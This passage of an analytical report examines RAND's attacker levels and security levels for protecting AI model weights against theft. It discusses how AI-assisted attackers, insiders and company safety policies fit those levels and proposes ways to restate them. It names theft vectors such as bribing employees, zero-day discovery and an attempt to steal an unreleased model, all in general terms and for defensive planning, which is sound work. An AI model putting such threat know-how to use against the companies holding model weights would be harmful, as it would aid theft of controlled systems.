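A restricted model also differs from a traditional state secret because the public knows it exists. Defenders who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis could not design ciphers to resist it, but defenders who read OpenAI's announcement can prepare for an attacker who finds browser flaws quickly, even if they don't know which flaws. OC5's expertise also includes recruiting sources and running physical operations, which Astra's cyber results don't cover. Full access to Astra would therefore give a ten-person team one advantage similar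 to OC5's, but it would not make the team's operation OC5.

A state can combine such a model with the resources it already has. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, describes a US presidential memorandum of 5 June that promises national security staff the most capable models "without delay". An intelligence agency could also train a model on its own secret techniques, which would not be in any public model's training data. Restrictions meant for attackers can also slow defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Safety controls on the commercial AI services it tried blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model instead.

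Criminals are trying to get restricted models too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed. If one had led to the weights of a model with strong cyber skills, the thief could have used it without supervision in the next attack. A successful OC3 theft could therefore raise the level of later operations.

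### No level above OC5

The OC5 reference operation is the top of the scale. Suppose an OC5 team keeps its thousand specialists and spends half of its $1 billion on AI. If AI costs $7 to $71 per human-equivalent hour, the team's total labour would be 2 to 13 times that of the reference team, which works without AI. At 13 times, the operation clearly exceeds the reference operation and, if the scale is taken literally, falls outside it. The OC5 examples would still include it, because it is among the operations that a leading state prioritises most.

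Even without AI, a state could exceed OC5 by spending $3 billion instead of $1 billion on a target it badly wanted. AI makes exceeding OC5 more likely because the extra capability no longer requires thousands more specialists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still kept OC5 as the highest level in 2026.

In practice, most people would call these operations OC5, but then the level would have no upper limit, and nobody could test whether SL5 stops every attacker in it. Giving the reference team AI would restore the limit, but the limit would need regular revision. A sixth level would leave the 2024 benchmark unchanged, but it would have added little practical advice in 2024, when RAND thought that nobody could yet build SL5. A sixth level matters more now to a company designing an SL5 system, because the system may take years to build and its first serious attackers will almost certainly use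 AI.

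## How later frameworks use and restate the levels

When RAND reused the five definitions in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues changed the attacker's goal but not the description of the attacker. Companies that borrow the levels mostly keep the kinds of attacker but drop the resource figures, which makes the levels harder to apply to attackers who use AI.

### The same attackers after a different target

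Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a new target, training methods and design know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from the work on weights. The other six mostly involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder or drawing out a secret in conversation. A parallel set of defences, ISL1 to ISL5, matches the same five attacker levels. A company can choose different levels for weights and insights, such as WSL4 and ISL2 respectively if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

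Twenty experts provided the ratings. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The team's labels for sorting the experts' remarks included one for attacks that use autonomous agents, but the team did not add AI to the attacker definitions.

The experts answered yes or no on whether each vector was feasible, and the team converted the combined answers to a scale from 1 to 5. These scores may mean something different from the 2024 scores, although they look alike. If all 20 experts thought an amateur had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with a vector, the 2024 score would be 2. If the new scale follows the share of experts who say yes, the score would be 5 if they all consider 30 per cent feasible and 1 if none of them does. A change between the two sets of scores therefore doesn't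 show that attackers have improved.

The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed logins, configuration mistakes, deceiving employees, former employees and tampering with outside software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks require little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's human and process failures. In the 2024 scores for weights, tampering with outside software became feasible only at OC2. Hardware tampering remained much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

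An attacker's level also predicts less about the outcome when the target is an idea rather than model weights. Stealing the password to one researcher's documents is usually an early step towards the weights, but it may be all an attacker needs if the documents explain a new training method. Some leaks require no particular capability from an attacker, since an employee can reveal a method by talking too freely at a conference.

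Like RAND's 2024 security levels, the definitions of ISL1 to ISL5 repeat only the attackers' titles and examples and leave out the staff, time and budget figures.

### What companies keep

Company policies describe attackers even more loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveys how twelve developers' safety policies describe people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four of the policies don't describe such people at all, and most of the others use terms like "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them.

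Only one of the passages Zhang quotes, from the AI company Magic, gives a sum of money. It describes an attacker who is as able as a talented computer science undergraduate and has three months and $1 million of computing power. By RAND's figures, this is one person with the time and budget of an OC3 team. Labelling the attacker by type, such as "student", would leave out the $1 million that makes the attacker dangerous.

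Unlike RAND's levels, which describe people who would steal a model, these policies mostly describe people who would misuse one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) connected the two groups by arguing that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons were "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of RAND OC3 groups" (quoted in Zhang). That argument is weaker if these actors can also use AI to steal the model.

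According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version introduces a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced nonstate actors. Both kinds of attacker belong to OC3, so Google has named much of OC3 without adopting SL3. An outsider can't tell from the plus sign how many of SL3's measures Google has added.

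The recommended level isn't a strict minimum either. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to accept a model's security as adequate for other reasons, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. A model's security could match those companies' defences even if none of them would stop an OC3 team.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of April 2026, as Zhang quotes it, refers to "individual users and relatively small teams" and, for new kinds of weapon, to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The wording covers team size, skill and resources, but "moderately resourced" could mean $50,000 or $5 million. Zhang found no description of cyberattackers in the policy.

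According to the same survey, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to novices, experts, terrorists and professional hackers. The framework ties security to what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a model's "High" capability triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had yet to specify its response to "Critical" capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version in August, so the 2025 version may soon be out of date.

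OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It describes the company's security in terms of international standards such as ISO 27001, outside assessments and layered controls. These are useful evidence of good management, but they don't translate into an OC level. The framework also treats attackers who use AI as a central risk. Its middle tier for cyber capability includes models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger operations. A company whose model reaches that tier has good reason to reconsider who could steal it.

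RAND's levels also appear in guidance on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers write a safety and security framework. METR, a research nonprofit that studies AI risks, has written a sample framework that sets RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum for security. In a revised sample, METR (2025) marks which parts come from the Code, which from Californian law and which from neither. Because some of the sample comes from outside the Code, it is weak evidence that the Code itself requires SL3.

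| Text | How it describes attackers | Resource figures | Where attackers with AI come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2026 definitions | Reference operations and example actors | Yes | In the analysis of experts' remarks, but not in the definitions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced nonstate actors | None in the description of Level 2+ | Misuse of a released or stolen model |
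| Anthropic, April 2026 | Size, skill and resources in words | None in Zhang's quotations | Misuse of a model for weapons |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts, terrorists, hackers, small organisations | None in Zhang's quotations or the cyber tiers | Tiers for the help a model gives |
| METR's sample for the EU Code | RAND's SL3 | Only through RAND's definition of OC3 | Monitoring for misuse after release |

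METR's method names no attackers, but it carries over more of the definition than Google's does. A reader who looks up SL3 finds OC3 and its ten-person team, but whether that team has AI remains unresolved.

### A reference team with dated tools

RAND could answer that question by defining each reference team's tools as those available in May 2024. OpenAI already does something similar for biological and chemical weapons, where it measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

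The lone professional with $10,000 and AI agents would then be OC3, and newer models would not change the standard. The definition would still need its insider clause, because the date does not address the case of the disgruntled senior researcher.

The comparison in the added phrase is hard to test, but trials that measure how much AI helps people offer one method. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices using several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices using ordinary internet search. A similar trial could compare a lone professional using current AI agents with a team limited to older tools. A full-length OC3 control group would cost up to $1 million by RAND's figures, so researchers would probably have to use short tasks and extrapolate.

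### Regular rescoring

Another option is to keep the definitions and update the feasibility scores. The professional with AI would stay at OC2, as attackers do in SaferAI's models, and the OC2 scores would rise.

Rescoring could also help with insiders if experts gave them their own column, separate from the criminal teams at OC3.

Rescoring is slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report 14 months after the workshop. In roughly that time, the best models went from failing all of AISI's hardest short cyber tasks to completing most of them. Scores collected before such a change may be out of date by the time they are published.

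Scoring all 44 vectors at five levels takes 220 scores, or 264 with a separate column for insiders. RAND could rescore only the seven vectors that it expected in 2024 to change quickly, which would take 35 scores but leave out zero-day discovery, where recent models have made some of their clearest progress. A better short list would be based on evidence about current models, even if the list changed each time.

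The drawback for readers is that every security level would need a year attached, because a contract requiring "RAND SL3" would otherwise not specify the version.

### A list of abilities

The levels could instead list what an attacker can do. OpenAI defines its cyber tiers this way, although they grade models and not attackers.

An OC3 list might include finding a zero-day in software the target uses, bribing an employee and copying weights with an authorised login. Each result would count the same whether a person or an AI agent produced it. Researchers could test some items directly on simulated networks.

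The insider fits easily into such a list, because authorised access is one of the abilities. It is harder to decide how many of the abilities an attacker needs. If one is enough, the insider counts as OC3, and so does an amateur whose AI finds a single zero-day. If all are required, the insider does not qualify, and the professional with AI stays at OC2 because they have no employee to bribe.

Each ability also needs a precise standard. OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets from hardened ones, but two testers could easily disagree about which kind they had attacked. Adding such standards would make the definitions much longer than RAND's, which fit on a single page.

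### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes, with 29 tiers in total. Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, from writing prompts to inventing new methods. Domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about hacking or weapons without help from AI. Organisation ranges from a lone actor to an institution of more than 100 people, and infrastructure ranges from public resources to large facilities. The other two attributes are finance and time, whose tiers overlap with RAND's figures.

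| Tier | Finance | RAND level with that budget | Time | RAND level with that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | OC1 | Under 24 hours | None |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | OC2 | One day to one week | OC1 |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | OC3 | One week to one month | OC2 |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | OC4 | One to six months | OC3 |
| 5 | Over $10 million | OC5 | Over six months | OC4 and OC5 |

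The finance tiers match RAND's budgets closely, with boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million in both. The match only modestly supports RAND's figures, because Zhang used RAND's definitions as a source for the attributes. The tier boundaries also have separate evidence, mostly from terrorism. Nearly all of the 40 plots in a study of western Europe cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

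Few of these cases resemble the theft of a file. The ransomware group Conti comes closer. Zhang puts its campaigns in the fourth tier, which corresponds to OC4's budget. But Zhang's source reports that Conti spent $6 million over a year, while RAND counts only the money for one operation. If Conti spread that sum evenly over ten victims, each attack would cost $600,000, which is within OC3's limit.

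The time tiers combine data on how long terrorists plan attacks with data on how long hackers stay in a network before someone detects them. In 272 terrorism cases, about a quarter of the plots took up to 20 days to plan and another quarter took 286 days or more. For hacking, Zhang uses data from the security company Mandiant, which show a median of 14 days before detection in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that planning time and time to detection cover different phases of an operation. A group could prepare for six months and be detected within a day of entering the network, so time to detection is a poor guide to how long the whole operation took.

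Zhang separates the shortest times partly because AI may speed up attacks. This is useful for classifying an amateur who now needs hours instead of days. Among the longest times, a year-long OC4 operation and an OC5 operation lasting several years fall into the same tier.

The next table applies all six attributes to the two test cases. The tiers are judgements, especially for skill.

| Attribute | Professional with AI agents | Disgruntled senior researcher |
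|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Domain knowledge (hacking) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | 1 or 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Finance | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Time | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The profile separates what the professional knows from their skill with AI, which makes it harder to count the same help twice. But it doesn't record which model they use, so the same profile could describe someone with a weak model in 2024 and someone with a very strong one in 2026. Zhang designed the taxonomy for testing a particular model before its release, when the model is already known. Anyone using it to grade thieves would have to add the model and the date.

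The insider's access counts as "privileged" infrastructure, the second of four tiers. A gang that runs its own servers is in the third tier, even if it has no access to the target. If the gang recruits the insider, it stays in the third tier, so its profile doesn't show the change that matters most to the company. A separate attribute for starting access would fix this.

The six attributes give 12,500 possible profiles, and Zhang doesn't combine the attributes into an overall rank. That is reasonable for designing tests, since the taxonomy can still help an evaluator choose participants, tools and time limits. Zhang also proposes that developers publish their profiles in advance and have outsiders check that the tests match. But a company choosing its defences still needs to know which profiles are harder to stop.

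### Choosing a restatement

| Restatement | Professional with AI | Insider | Cost in simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference team with dated tools | Moves to OC3 | Still needs a special clause | One more phrase, but a comparison that gets harder each year |
| Regular rescoring | Stays at OC2, whose scores rise | Clear only with a separate column | A year on every security level |
| List of abilities | OC2 or OC3, depending on how many items count | Fits if one ability is enough | Much longer definitions |
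| Six attributes | Shows skill with AI separately | Shows access, but not how much | 12,500 profiles without a ranking |

It is probably best to define the levels themselves by the tools available on a stated date, and to specify the attacker's starting access. This keeps five ordered levels and consistently handles a professional who uses AI. The definition of an OC3 attack also stays the same when the scores change, so RAND could update its advice on defences without regrading old attacks.

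A company policy could take the same approach in one sentence, for example by promising to stop "ten professionals with the AI tools of May 2024, several months and $1 million, including when one of them is an employee". This wording is longer than "well-resourced nonstate actors", but an outside tester could work out from it what to try.
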